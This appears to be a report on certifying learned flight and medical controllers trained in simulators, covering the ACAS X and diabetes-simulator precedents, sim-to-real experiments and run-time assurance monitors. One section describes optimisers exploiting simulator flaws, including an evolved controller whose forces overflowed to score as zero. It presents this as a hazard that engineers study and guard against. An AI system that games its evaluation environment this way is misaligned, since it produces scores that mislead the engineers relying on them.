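Road-vehicle regulators have started to make credibility assessment a legal requirement. S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems* reports that common rules have been adopted that require credible testing in simulation, on tracks and on real roads. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, manufacturers have to demonstrate the credibility of all three methods. The requirement makes sense for track tests too, because a dummy pedestrian on an empty track behaves differently from a person in traffic.

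An earlier UN regulation, on systems that assist a driver, has an annex on assessing a virtual toolchain, which is everything that produces the simulated result, including the models of the vehicle, its sensors and the traffic. The UN's approach covers five properties: what the toolchain can do, how accurately it reproduces target data, how sound its data and algorithms are, how much skill its users need, and whether it suits the purpose. The manufacturer has to justify the purpose and the tolerances, so two manufacturers could reasonably set different ones.

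Regulators still disagree about some of the details. GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* summarises a May 2026 workshop on using virtual tests more widely in vehicle approval. Participants had yet to agree on issues including uncertainties, safety margins and credibility levels.

*UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, a blog post by Foretellix, which sells testing tools, reports that the UN regulation takes effect in January 2027 and requires evidence of coverage. Coverage shows which situations a manufacturer has tested, but not whether the simulator reproduced them correctly.

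### Simulators for pilots

Aviation authorities have decades of experience with the simulators used to train pilots. An operator demonstrates a simulator's quality in a qualification test guide, which compares the simulator's responses with data from the aircraft. For example, the established tests allow the simulator's pitch to differ from the aircraft's by up to 1.5 degrees, or its pitch rate by up to 2 degrees per second, after a quick elevator movement. Pilots also fly the simulator and judge whether it handles like the aircraft.

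Europe adopted new rules for qualifying flight simulators in 2026. The existing rules sort simulators into fixed types and levels. The new rules give each simulator a capability signature, which EASA describes as a list of defined features with a fidelity level for each. Halldale's *EASA Announces 'The Most Significant Evolution of Flight Simulation Qualification in Europe'* explains that training organisations may choose a device to suit a training objective. For practising cockpit procedures, for instance, accurate switches and displays may matter more than motion. The new rules apply from 30 April 2028, and AFM's *EASA introduces capability based FSTD qualification framework in 2026* (2026) reports that the existing standards remain in force until then.

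A capability signature would be a useful model for an environment definition because it shows which features are accurate and which are crude. But a simulator's certificate would not by itself qualify it for training a policy, because the European Union regulation defines these simulators as devices "for pilot training, testing and checking".

There are practical reasons for that limit. A policy learns only from what the simulator gives it, whereas a pilot arrives with some idea of how an aircraft should behave and can recognise when a simulator feels wrong. An instructor also watches the pilot, who later flies the real aircraft under supervision.

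### How an optimiser finds the simulator's mistakes

An optimiser automatically favours behaviour that raises its score, including behaviour that exploits flaws in the simulator, whereas pilots do not usually look for such flaws. Suppose a simulator is correct in 99.9% of situations and gives the aircraft free lift in the other 0.1%. Engineers who check 300 situations at random have only a 26% chance of finding the error, and a pilot in an ordinary lesson will probably never encounter it. But a policy that encounters the free lift during millions of practice runs may learn to reach those situations every time.

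Small random errors also cause the simulation optimisation bias described earlier, which grows as the search widens. Suppose several manoeuvres are equally good, but each simulated score has a random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one point. The highest-scoring of 10 manoeuvres is then overrated by about 1.5 points on average, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 by about 3.2.

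*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes a case from aviation. In the 1990s, Robert Feldt used an evolutionary algorithm to design a controller for an arresting system, which stops a landing aircraft with a cable and brakes. The algorithm was supposed to keep the forces low, and it soon found solutions that scored almost perfectly. These solutions applied forces so large that the number overflowed and the simulator recorded them as zero. The same commands would have been disastrous on a real aircraft.

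Feldt's algorithm used evolution rather than reinforcement learning, but both methods search for whatever scores well. The mistake resembles the overflow on Ariane 5. That overflow occurred on the rocket's planned trajectory, whereas Feldt's algorithm kept selecting controllers that triggered the fault.

One simple defence, which NASA recommends, is to program the simulator to detect and report overflow, out-of-range inputs and similar errors. During training, engineers could also end an episode whenever the policy leaves the domain of validation. Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) did something similar in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, where a policy controlled the hot plasma in an experimental fusion reactor. They used the reward and the conditions for ending an episode to keep the policy away from states that the simulator modelled poorly.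 This approach works only for weaknesses that engineers already know about.

### Experiments on real hardware

OpenAI measured the sim-to-real gap directly in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018). A robot hand had to turn a block to a series of up to 50 target orientations without dropping it. The policy trained entirely in a physics simulator. In most training runs, the researchers varied the physical properties, added noise to the measurements, and imitated hardware problems such as delays and slack in the motors.

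| Policy and setting | Median number of successful rotations |
| --- | --- |
| All variations in training, tested in simulation | 50 |
| All variations in training, tested on the real hand | 13 |
| Without varied physics, real hand | 2 |
| Without imitated hardware problems, real hand | 2 |
| Without any variations, real hand | 0 |

The simulated score was at the maximum, so no one could have predicted from it how well the policy would do on the real hand. The lower rows suggest that physical properties and hardware imperfections both contribute to the gap, but they don't account for the best policy's remaining drop from 50 in simulation to 13 on the real hand. Real-hand results also varied widely between trials, with only ten trials for each policy.

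Bøhn, Coates and colleagues (2021) trained a policy in simulation to control the attitude of a small fixed-wing drone, then used it to fly the drone without further learning. In *Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs*, they report performance comparable to that of a widely used conventional autopilot. It was crucial that the training environment included both a substantial delay between command and response and varied aircraft dynamics.

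Delay is expected to matter because it reduces phase margin, and training without delay doesn't reward a policy for keeping spare margin. The researchers also analysed a linear approximation of their policy, which makes the policy easier to compare with a conventional control law.

Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) went further by measuring and correcting the simulator's errors. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, they trained a drone to race through a series of gates. They flew an early policy on the real drone, recorded how its motion and position estimates differed from the simulation, added models of those differences to the simulator, and continued training. The resulting policy won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. Of its ten losses, four came from hitting the opponent, four from hitting a gate and two from being slower.

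Those results compare the policy with people, so they do not measure the remaining gap between the simulator and the real system. The policy had no information about the other drone, so the collisions with opponents suggest that something was missing from the environment. The corrections came from one type of drone on one track, so the researchers would need new measurements before relying on them elsewhere.

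A much larger test used the X-62A, an F-16 fighter that the US Air Force has modified to try out experimental flight control software. In December 2022, it flew under the control of machine learning agents from a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. DARPA reported no major issues but "some differences" from the simulation results, which it considered normal for a move to live flight. In September 2023, the aircraft flew practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The safety pilots on board the X-62A did not have to take over during the dogfights.

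DARPA's public announcements did not include scores for simulation and flight, so outsiders cannot tell how large the differences between the two were or what caused them. The announcements describe 21 test flights and changes to more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the same period. Even 21 flights without a failure, all using the same software, would show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 13% per flight. The flights show that learned agents can fly a fighter under supervision, but they are weak evidence about rare failures.

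### Project Bluebird's airspace

The digital twin of London airspace described earlier comes from Project Bluebird. Its agents give instructions to aircraft, such as a new heading or flight level, instead of moving control surfaces. The simulator therefore has to reproduce how crews and aircraft respond to these instructions, which depends on things a controller cannot see, such as an aircraft's weight.

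The usual performance model produces a single climb profile for each type of aircraft. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* replaces the model's fixed values for speed, thrust and drag with random ones based on past flights, but keeps its energy equations so that every climb stays physically plausible. Without this variation, an agent could memorise exact flight paths that no real aircraft would follow. The twin also shows agents only the forecast wind, while the wind acting on the aircraft can differ.

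A random simulator needs a different kind of check, because no single prediction has to be right. Keane and colleagues propose measuring how often the predicted range includes the real flight path. If the twin gives a 95% range for each of 1,000 held-back flights, about 950 flights should fall inside their ranges. A result of 850 would mean the ranges are too narrow, and 990 would mean they are too wide.

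The overall figure can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose five flights in six are cruising and the rest are climbing, and the ranges include 99% of the cruising flights but only 75% of the climbing ones. The overall figure is still 95%, but the twin would make climbing aircraft look much more predictable than they are. Engineers should therefore check each phase of flight separately.

The twin can simulate traffic up to 200 times faster than real time, so 10,000 hours of training would take about 50 hours at top speed. The agent controls one or more sectors (blocks of airspace), while aircraft elsewhere repeat their recorded historical flights until they enter a simulated sector. This gives the agent realistic traffic, but recorded aircraft cannot react to the agent's actions. If the reward did not account for what happens beyond the sector boundary, an agent could learn to push its problems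 into the next sector. People can control neighbouring sectors in the twin at the same time, which would help testers notice this.

Project Bluebird also plans a live shadow trial, in which agents would work with current traffic. This would test their decisions in situations that nobody selected or simulated in advance. It would provide less evidence about the consequences of those decisions, because in a pure shadow trial the real aircraft follow the human controller's instructions.

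### Can anyone judge fidelity in general?

The usual view is that engineers only have to judge a simulator for a stated use, not show that it is accurate in general. Comparison arguably cannot show that a simulator fully matches reality, because there is no end to the ways in which they might differ. NASA agrees that an exact model is impossible, and adds that it would be undesirable because unnecessary detail costs money and distracts from the question. Whether a simplification is acceptable depends on the use. For example, treating air as a perfect gas works well for many flights below or slightly above the speed of sound, but may fail for a spacecraft entering an atmosphere.

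The reply is convincing for a verification environment because the policy is frozen, the safety property is known, and engineers can record which states the policy visits and take measurements there.

The stated use "train a landing policy" is not precise enough for a training environment. The states where the simulator must match reality depend on what the policy learns, which depends on the simulator. Engineers can train a policy, see which states it reaches, compare the simulator with reality in those states, correct the simulator, and repeat. They can stop when a newly trained policy stays within the states they have checked. This may not happen quickly, since each correction may lead the next policy into unchecked states.

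Some states are also too dangerous to measure, such as a severe gust just above the runway. For these, engineers must rely on the physics in the model and on measurements from milder gusts.

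## Where have authorities accepted modelled environments before?

Authorities have accepted modelled environments in aviation and diabetes care, where nobody can test a controller by staging thousands of near-collisions between airliners or giving patients overdoses of insulin. The FAA led the development of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system whose decisions a computer calculated from a model of the airspace. The FDA accepted a simulator of type 1 diabetes in place of animal trials. Neither approval was for a policy trained by reinforcement learning, although ACAS X is close to one.

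### The rules that ACAS X replaces

Large passenger and cargo aircraft carry a system called TCAS II, which tracks nearby aircraft and tells the pilot to climb or descend if one gets too close. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes how TCAS extends both flight paths in straight lines. If the aircraft will soon pass too close, it predicts the effect of climbing and of descending, assuming that the pilot reacts after 5 seconds and then accelerates at a quarter of g. It picks the direction that gives more separation, then the gentlest climb or descent rate that gives enough separation.

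Suppose TCAS tells the pilot of a level aircraft to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, which is 25 feet per second. At a quarter of g, the aircraft takes about 3.1 seconds to reach that rate. Once it has done so, the height gained T seconds after the advisory is

25 · (T − 5 − 1.55) feet

This gives 336 feet after 20 seconds but only 86 after 10. Engineers usually define a near mid-air collision as two aircraft passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally, so 10 seconds is not enough against an intruder at the same height. If the pilot takes 10 seconds to react instead of 5, the gain after 20 seconds drops to 211 feet.

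Over the years, engineers added many rules to the TCAS logic to cope with noisy sensors and with pilots who do not respond as assumed. The project report *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (2010) says the justification for some of these rules has been lost. The assumption about pilots also played a part in the 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany. TCAS told one crew to climb, but they followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend. The other crew was descending as TCAS had instructed, and the logic did not reverse that advice when the first aircraft failed to climb.

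### How a computer worked out the table

MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which had helped develop TCAS, designed ACAS X differently. Its engineers wrote the problem as a Markov decision process and had a computer find the best advisory for every state.

The state describes where the two aircraft are and how they are moving. In the simplified version that Kochenderfer and colleagues plot, it consists of the relative altitude, the vertical speeds and the time until a potential collision. The full state also includes the advisory already in force, because reversing an advisory carries a separate penalty. To make a table, the engineers divide each quantity into steps. For example, 33 relative altitudes, 25 vertical speeds for each aircraft, 40 seconds and 12 advisories would give 9.9 million states. Kochenderfer and colleagues say the real problem may need up to 10 million.

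A near mid-air collision carries a large penalty and an advisory a small one, with extra penalties for reversing an advisory or demanding a faster climb. The computer then works backwards from the moment of potential collision, a method called dynamic programming.

For example, using invented numbers, suppose two aircraft are at the same altitude with two decisions left. A collision carries a penalty of 1,000 and an alert a penalty of 10. The computer starts with the last decision. If the system stays silent there, the aircraft collide 40% of the time, for an average penalty of 400. If it alerts, they still collide 1% of the time, so the average penalty is 10 for the alert plus 10 for the collision risk, or 20, and alerting is better.

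The computer then moves back one step. An alert here would fail only 0.2% of the time, and its expected penalty is 10 + 2 = 12. If the system waits, there is a 70% chance that the aircraft drift apart on their own and a 30% chance that it reaches the last decision, which has an expected penalty of 20. The expected penalty for waiting is therefore 0.3 × 20 = 6, which is lower than 12, so the table entry for this state is "wait".

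When an intruder is at nearly the same height, ACAS X may delay an alert until it becomes clearer which aircraft will end up higher. This surprised engineers who had worked for years on TCAS, which has no such delay.

The entry depends on both the costs and the dynamics. If a collision cost 10,000, waiting would cost 33 and alerting immediately would cost 30, so the system would alert at once. It would also alert at once if the chance of drifting apart were only 30%, because waiting would then cost 14 instead of 6.

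The calculation took about 10 minutes on a desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 megabytes. In flight, the system estimates the state once a second. Because its sensors are imperfect, each estimate is a set of possible states with probabilities, and the system uses all of them when it looks up what to do.

### What the model assumes about pilots

Kochenderfer and colleagues give an example of how an assumption about the environment affects a system's behaviour. In a simplified model where every pilot takes exactly 5 seconds to respond, the best policy never alerts in the last 5 seconds before a potential collision, because an alert would incur a penalty and could not help. Real pilots sometimes respond faster, so a late alert might still prevent the collision. When the model allows for fast responses, the best policy also alerts closer to the collision.

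In *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer warn that earlier optimised logic assumed a fixed pilot response to every alert, and that safety can degrade when pilots respond differently in flight. The pilot response model behind ACAS X gives some probability to a wide variety of response delays.

This is the same dependence on the environment that makes learned policies hard to certify, but three things make ACAS X easier. Its designers gave the computer the transition probabilities, so it did not have to discover them by trial and error. Dynamic programming has no random element, and anyone who repeats the calculation with the same model gets the same table. Engineers can also inspect every entry. The Delft framework would require an applicant to analyse the whole table at its two highest levels, and checking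 10 million entries at a million per second takes ten seconds. (The supercomputing centre MGHPCC's *ACAS X* page describes the system as using machine learning, which is true only in a loose sense.)

The table still does not show whether the transition probabilities are right. For that, the team needed data from outside the model.

### Testing ACAS X against other environments

Kochenderfer and colleagues describe four sources of test encounters:

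- Radar recordings of more than 100,000 real encounters in which TCAS had issued an alert.
- An encounter model of US airspace, which Lincoln Laboratory built from a large amount of radar data. Near mid-air collisions are so rare that recordings contain too few, so the model generates artificial encounters with realistic statistics.
- Models of particular procedures, such as approaches to parallel runways, into which testers can insert mistakes by pilots or controllers.
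- Stress tests, based on encounters recorded before TCAS existed and altered to go beyond the recorded range.

The table below gives the main results. The risk ratio is the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it.

| | TCAS II | ACAS X | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk ratio | 0.0896 | 0.0480 | −46% |
| Alerts when aircraft deliberately pass 500 feet apart | 42,079 | 18,598 | −56% |
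| Alerts when they deliberately pass 1,000 feet apart | 2,023 | 444 | −78% |
| Alerts on approaches to parallel runways | 7,580 | 10,363 | +37% |

The paper's text says in one place that ACAS X cuts collision risk by 47% and in another that it improves safety by 54%. The second figure is probably a slip, because 54% is the share of the risk that remains. The paper also claims 40% fewer alerts overall, but the counts in its chart imply a reduction of at most a third.

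ACAS X did worse than TCAS on parallel approaches because the optimisation model did not explicitly include them. Aircraft on parallel approaches fly close together on purpose, and a system that doesn't model this will tend to classify them as a threat. The team found the gap because the tests included parallel approaches. A list of what the training environment contained would have shown it before any test.

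The tests were less independent than this suggests. The team tuned the logic over six rounds, each time running the current version through all four sources and using the results to decide what to change, so the test encounters influenced the design. The radar recordings also favour ACAS X in any count of alerts. They contain only encounters in which TCAS alerted, so they cannot show how often ACAS X would alert when TCAS would not.

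Testing on sampled encounters can also miss a bad entry in the table. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Johns Hopkins University therefore checked a development version by proof. They wrote equations for two aircraft and worked out from which positions and speeds each advisory is safe. In some states, the table gave an advisory that did not qualify as safe under their theorem.

Whether such a counterexample is a fault depends on the assumptions. In the climbing example, if the intruder stays at the same height and the pilot reacts within 5 seconds, an advisory is safe when it comes at least 10.6 seconds before the aircraft meet. If the pilot may take up to 10 seconds, that rises to 15.6 seconds. A table that alerts at 12 seconds therefore passes only under the first assumption. The designers may have wanted that entry, because ACAS X is designed to balance the risk of unlikely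 events against the drawbacks of extra alerts, whereas a worst-case proof covers every event the equations allow. Counterexamples are most useful for showing engineers which states to review.

### From a table to a standard

A table suits certification well. Kochenderfer and colleagues expected authorities to standardise and certify the table, then give it to equipment manufacturers, who could install updates without changing any code.

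EUROCAE's *MOPS for ACAS Xa with ACAS Xo Functionality* (ED-256A, 2023) is the current European standard for the versions of ACAS X that replace TCAS on large aircraft. According to Unmanned Airspace's *Eurocae, RTCA agencies update minimum standards for airborne collision avoidance*, EUROCAE developed it jointly with the US body RTCA, and it supersedes an edition from October 2018. Some of its changes came from problems companies had when they first implemented the standard. SAE's *ARINC735C 735C Traffic Computer, ACAS-X, and ADS-B Functionality* (2022) lists the American counterparts, DO-385 for large aircraft and DO-386 for the unmanned version, ACAS Xu.

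FAA slides show how long it can take for equipment to be certified to a new standard. The FAA's approval route for ACAS Xa took effect in February 2020, and in March 2022 the FAA stopped accepting new applications for TCAS II equipment. When the FAA wrote the slides, some time after March 2022, it had still not certified any ACAS Xa equipment.

Approval of the ACAS X tables does not extend to the neural networks that compress them, such as those in the PYCASX research, because a network that reproduces a table imperfectly is a different policy.

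ACAS X is therefore a precedent for accepting a model's output. The FAA's programme paid for the model and oversaw the tuning, and equipment manufacturers do not have to defend the encounter data or the penalty assigned to an alert. An applicant with a learned flight controller would have to defend both the policy and the environment to an authority that had not helped build either.

### A simulator of people with diabetes

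The FDA went further in one respect, by accepting an environment that other developers could use. People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. An artificial pancreas measures glucose under the skin every few minutes, and its controller sets the dose that an insulin pump delivers. The dose matters because too much insulin can kill within hours and too little damages the body over years.

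Researchers at the universities of Virginia and Padova built a simulator for testing such controllers. Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues (2009), in *In Silico Preclinical Trials*, describe the first accepted version. It divides the body's glucose between two compartments. G_p is the amount in the blood and in tissues that exchange glucose with it quickly, and G_t is the amount in slower tissues such as muscle:

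dG_p/dt = EGP + Ra − U_ii − E − k₁·G_p + k₂·G_t

dG_t/dt = −U_id + k₁·G_p − k₂·G_t

Glucose enters the first compartment from the liver (EGP) and from meals (Ra). The brain and red blood cells use a constant amount (U_ii), and the kidneys remove some (E) when the level is very high. The terms with k₁ and k₂ describe the exchange between the compartments. Insulin reduces the liver's output and increases U_id, the amount that muscle and fat take up. Both effects lag behind the dose because insulin takes time to get from under the skin into the blood.

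The model has 26 free parameters, and each virtual patient is one set of values for them. The simulator contains 300 virtual patients, with 100 each of adults, adolescents and children. It also simulates three glucose sensors, with their delays and errors, and two insulin pumps. It therefore covers the dynamics, delays, sensor errors and actuators of an environment definition, while the user supplies the meals.

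Simulation allows tests that nobody could carry out on people. In one, a pump jams and delivers insulin at its maximum rate of 150 units an hour. The glucose level of a virtual patient who is very sensitive to insulin falls from 110 to 70 milligrams per decilitre, the usual threshold for low glucose, in 37.5 minutes. By then the pump has delivered about 94 units, twice what the average virtual adult uses in a day. A patient with low sensitivity takes more than two hours to reach the threshold, so a pump alarm that sounds after 45 minutes would be early enough for that patient but too late for the sensitive one.

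### What the FDA accepted

In January 2008, the FDA accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal trials of certain insulin treatments, including automatic controllers. Kovatchev and colleagues argue that 300 varied virtual patients represent the differences between people better than a small group of animals does. In April 2008, the FDA allowed a human trial of a controller whose only evidence of safety and effectiveness came from simulation.

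This permission, called an investigational device exemption, allows researchers to test a device under supervision but does not allow anyone to sell it. Kovatchev and colleagues say that good results in simulation do not guarantee good results in people, and that simulation cannot replace clinical trials. They also call it premature to claim that the simulator has FDA approval, though many later papers describe it as "FDA-approved".

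*Multinational Study of Subcutaneous Model-Predictive Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes Mellitus* (Kovatchev, Cobelli and colleagues, 2010) reports that the team designed its controller entirely in simulation, using 300 virtual patients. The University of Virginia announced in 2009 that 20 patients had tried the system: 11 in the United States, six in Italy and three in France.

Largely the same group had built the simulator and used it to design and test the controller. The simulated results were therefore weak evidence, given the argument against using one simulator for both design and testing. The human trial provided the independent check, and doctors could intervene if the controller chose a bad dose. The FDA could reasonably trust the simulator because it relied on simulation for only one step.

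The system used model-predictive control rather than a learned policy. This type of controller uses a model to predict glucose over the next few hours for various possible doses, applies the best dose, and repeats the calculation when the next reading arrives. Like ACAS X, it depends on a model that engineers can read.

### What trials on people revealed

Some of the simulator's early predictions were accurate. In one demonstration, a simple feedback controller gave too much insulin after meals, so glucose fell too low a few hours later. Doctors had seen the same effect in patients.

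But the virtual patients had an odd origin. Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues (2014), in *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*, explain that reliable data on how the parameters vary together were available only for adults without diabetes. The team shifted the averages to represent adults with diabetes and kept the variation between people the same. It then shifted the averages again for adolescents and children. The virtual children were therefore two adjustments away from the people who supplied the data. (The team did compare them with glucose recordings from real children.)

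*The University of Virginia/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Matches the Glucose Traces* (Visentin, Dalla Man and colleagues, 2014) reports that low glucose occurred much more often in later trials of automatic controllers than the 2008 version of the simulator had predicted. An error in this direction is dangerous because a controller that looks safe in such a simulator may give too much insulin.

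The 2013 version corrects part of the physiology. Insulin's effect on glucose uptake now grows stronger as glucose falls from a patient's normal level to 60 milligrams per decilitre, so an overdose does more harm than the old equations predicted. It also includes glucagon, the hormone that raises glucose when it drops too far, and screens out virtual patients with implausible physiology. Visentin and colleagues compared 100 of the new virtual adults with patients from a clinical trial and found that low glucose was similarly frequent in both groups.

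Both versions were validated for a narrower domain than their users may have realised. Dalla Man and colleagues say the FDA had accepted them for a single meal only. Users could simulate several meals, but the results would not be realistic because the parameters stayed constant. The review *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* explains that the same meal produced the same glucose curve at breakfast, lunch and dinner. Even the 2009 paper by Kovatchev and colleagues illustrates the simulator with a three-day run of three meals a day.

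Visentin, Dalla Man and colleagues (2015), in *Circadian Variability of Insulin Sensitivity*, set out to add daily variation to the simulator after measurements suggested that insulin works less well at breakfast than later in the day, although the difference was not statistically significant in their small group of patients. Visentin, Schiavon and colleagues (2018), in *The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Goes From Single Meal to Single Day*, extended the simulator's domain to a whole day, including the rise in glucose that occurs at night.

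The simulator also omits exercise. *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients* points this out and uses a different simulator, with data from 20 patients who exercised. Exercise can lower glucose for hours, so a controller tested only on virtual patients who never exercise could give too much insulin to a patient who does.

### Learned insulin controllers

Researchers now use this simulator to train policies by reinforcement learning. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* combines a learned policy with model-predictive control and adds a limiter to guard against unsafe doses. The experiment used ten virtual adults and ten virtual children. The controller does not seem to have been tested on people since.

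The paper cites the FDA's acceptance as a reason to trust the simulator, but it used Simglucose, an open-source reimplementation in another programming language. The FDA accepted only the original, for tests before human trials. If Simglucose contains a programming error, a policy may learn to exploit it.

Ten virtual adults is also a very small sample. If a controller is dangerous for one adult in 100, there is a 90% chance that none of the ten is such a patient. With all 100 virtual adults in the full simulator, the chance falls to 37%.

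An older study, *Model-Free Machine Learning in Biomedicine*, used the full set of 100 adults for its most important experiments. It began with a smaller, 30-patient version of the simulator and excluded two of the simulated children because their glucose fluctuated excessively, which other teams had also observed. Removing them was right if they were physiologically impossible, and the 2013 version of the simulator screens for such cases. But if they represented children whose diabetes is hard to control, the study removed a fifth of its children, and the ones who most needed a safe controller. An applicant should have to establish which is true before excluding any patient.

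The original program's code is not public either. In a thesis at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, Erlbeck notes that users of the commercial version do not know how it works inside, which limits its use in research and led a Norwegian group to write its own. *Shortcomings in the Evaluation of Blood Glucose Forecasting* used an open-source version because the original accepts only algorithms built in one software package. The FDA did not examine the versions that outsiders can easily inspect.

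### How the two precedents compare

| | ACAS X | Diabetes simulator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the authority accepted | Finished decision logic, through a standard | The simulator, as a substitute for animal trials |
| Who built the environment | Lincoln Laboratory and partners, for the FAA | Two universities. A company sells a version |
| Calibration data | Radar recordings and observed pilot responses | At first, mainly adults without diabetes. Later, more data from patients |
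| Independence of the tests | Separate encounter data, but the team reused them in every round of tuning | For the first controller, none until the trial on people |
| Real-world evidence still needed | Flight tests and certification of each manufacturer's equipment | Clinical trials before anyone can sell a controller |
| Closeness to reinforcement learning | Same mathematical problem, solved exactly on a grid | Accepted for any suitable controller. Researchers have since trained policies in it |

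Neither authority relied on simulated results alone. For ACAS X, the FAA planned test flights in 2013 against other aircraft, some fitted with TCAS. These flights could show that the equipment worked and that pilots accepted its advice, but a few preplanned encounters provide almost no evidence about the risk ratio, which still depends on the encounter model.

An applicant seeking approval for a learned controller could cite ACAS X as precedent for replacing written rules with a cost function and a probabilistic model. The diabetes case supports the more modest request that an authority accept simulation as grounds for a supervised trial.

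### Would a shared environment suit other sectors?

Dalla Man and colleagues count 32 academic research groups that used the 2008 version of the diabetes simulator, and 63 publications. A shared environment lets an authority examine one simulator thoroughly instead of 32 superficially. It also lets people compare controllers directly, and small companies don't have to build their own simulators. *In silico preclinical trials* (Patek, Bequette and colleagues, 2009) gives guidelines for a common test procedure that would make it easier to get permission for a trial.

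The main argument against sharing the environment is that developers would overfit to it, meaning they would fit their controllers to its peculiarities. A controller that endangers 5% of adults would fail on about five of the 100 virtual adults, and its developers would adjust it until those five are safe. If the adjustments help only patients who closely resemble those five, the simulated failure rate drops to zero while the real one stays near 5%. A reinforcement learning algorithm can overfit without anyone intending it, because it may train on the same virtual patients millions of times.

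An authority could draw 100 new virtual adults from the same distributions for each final test. A controller that still endangered 5% of them would then have only a 0.6% chance of passing. New patients guard against memorisation of individual patients, but not against errors that all the virtual patients share. Those drawn from the 2008 version would respond to breakfast exactly as they did to dinner, and none of them would exercise. Only measurements on real people can expose a controller that depends on these errors.

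Sharing a model also concentrates errors. Suppose ten manufacturers each build a wind model for training landing policies, and each has a 20% chance of making the gusts too mild. On average, two of the ten get it wrong, and if their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten do is about one in ten million. If they all use a single model with the same 20% chance of error, the average number of flawed policies is still two, but the chance that all ten have the flaw rises to 20%.

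However, a private simulator can have the same errors, and outsiders are less likely to find them. Several teams noticed the same odd virtual children because they were all using the same set. Ten fleets that rely on one wind model would also produce data about its errors much faster than one fleet, provided somebody collects the data and updates the model.

Sharing a model works best where applicants face the same surroundings or control the same plant, as with the traffic in a country's airspace or human metabolism. Aircraft do not meet that condition, because each type responds differently to its controls. For a landing policy, an authority could supply the gusts, visibility and runway conditions, and each applicant could add a model of its own aircraft and validate it in flight tests. This would prevent applicants from choosing mild weather to suit their policies, much as the gust rule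 for large aircraft already prevents them from choosing favourable gusts.

The authority would also have to decide what happens to existing approvals when it corrects the environment. The FDA's 2008 decision raised a milder form of this problem, because permission for a trial ends with the trial. A certified landing policy might stay in service for 30 years, and a correction to the gust model in the fifth year could show that the policy had been landing in conditions where it should have gone around.

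## How is a controller kept within its certified environment in service?

A landing policy that stays in service for 30 years will eventually meet gusts, faults or traffic that its environment definition left out. Run-time assurance limits the consequences by using a simple program to monitor the policy in flight and hand control to a backup before the aircraft reaches a state from which the backup could not recover. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) presents this as a complement to testing and verification, because complete verification of realistic learned systems is not yet feasible.

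ASTM F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), is the current edition of an industry standard on the subject. ASTM wrote it for unmanned aircraft but expects that parts of it may suit crewed ones. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who include engineers from the FAA and Boeing, explain the reasoning behind the revision. An applicant would still need the certification authority to accept the standard as a means of compliance.

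### How the monitor decides

ASTM calls the learned policy a "complex function", a term for anything that has not gone through accepted design assurance. In a typical system, the following happens several times a second:

1. An input manager checks the sensor data and rejects impossible or inconsistent readings.
2. The policy proposes an action.
3. The safety monitor predicts the state that this action would lead to, and whether the backup could still keep the system safe from there.
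4. If it could, a switch passes the action on.
5. If not, the switch hands control to the backup, which ASTM calls the recovery function.
6. The monitor may return control to the policy once the danger has passed.

Suppose a policy drives a vehicle along a straight track towards an obstacle. The backup brakes with deceleration a. If the handover and the brakes together take a time τ to respond, a vehicle with speed v needs a distance of

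v·τ + v²/(2a)

to stop. The first term is the reaction distance and the second is the braking distance. The monitor passes an action only if the predicted distance to the obstacle is at least this long at the predicted speed.

Let a be 2 metres per second squared and τ half a second. The monitor checks every half second, and the policy commands an acceleration of 1 metre per second squared.

| | First check | Second check |
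| --- | --- | --- |
| Current distance and speed | 40 m, 10 m/s | 34.9 m, 10.5 m/s |
| Predicted distance and speed | 34.9 m, 10.5 m/s | 29.5 m, 11 m/s |
| Distance needed to stop | 32.8 m | 35.8 m |
| Decision | Pass the action | Switch to the backup |

At the second check, the backup takes over at 34.9 metres, needs 32.8, and stops about 2 metres short of the obstacle.

But the formula assumes that the speed stays constant until the brakes respond. If the vehicle keeps accelerating during that half second, it covers 5.4 metres, reaches 11 metres per second and needs another 30.3 metres to stop. The vehicle needs 35.6 metres in total, so it hits the obstacle. ASTM requires designers to account for every delay from the sensor input to the end of the recovery.

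For a vehicle on a track, one formula describes all the states from which the backup can recover, but aircraft usually have no such formula. Engineers can calculate an approximate boundary in advance, which makes each check fast. But *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) points out that the guarantee is then only as accurate as the approximation, and that a restrictive approximation makes the monitor switch too early. Engineers can instead have the system simulate the backup from each predicted state during operation, which takes more computing power.

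### Does this remove the need to certify the policy?

The case for run-time assurance is that the certification authority can concentrate on the monitor, the switch and the backup. These are conventional programs with written requirements, so DO-178C applies to them. The learned policy can be completely opaque, provided that the monitor catches every dangerous action. Dunlap, van Wijk and Hobbs (2023), in *Run Time Assurance for Autonomous Spacecraft Inspection*, argue that engineers can design the monitor completely independently of the main controller.

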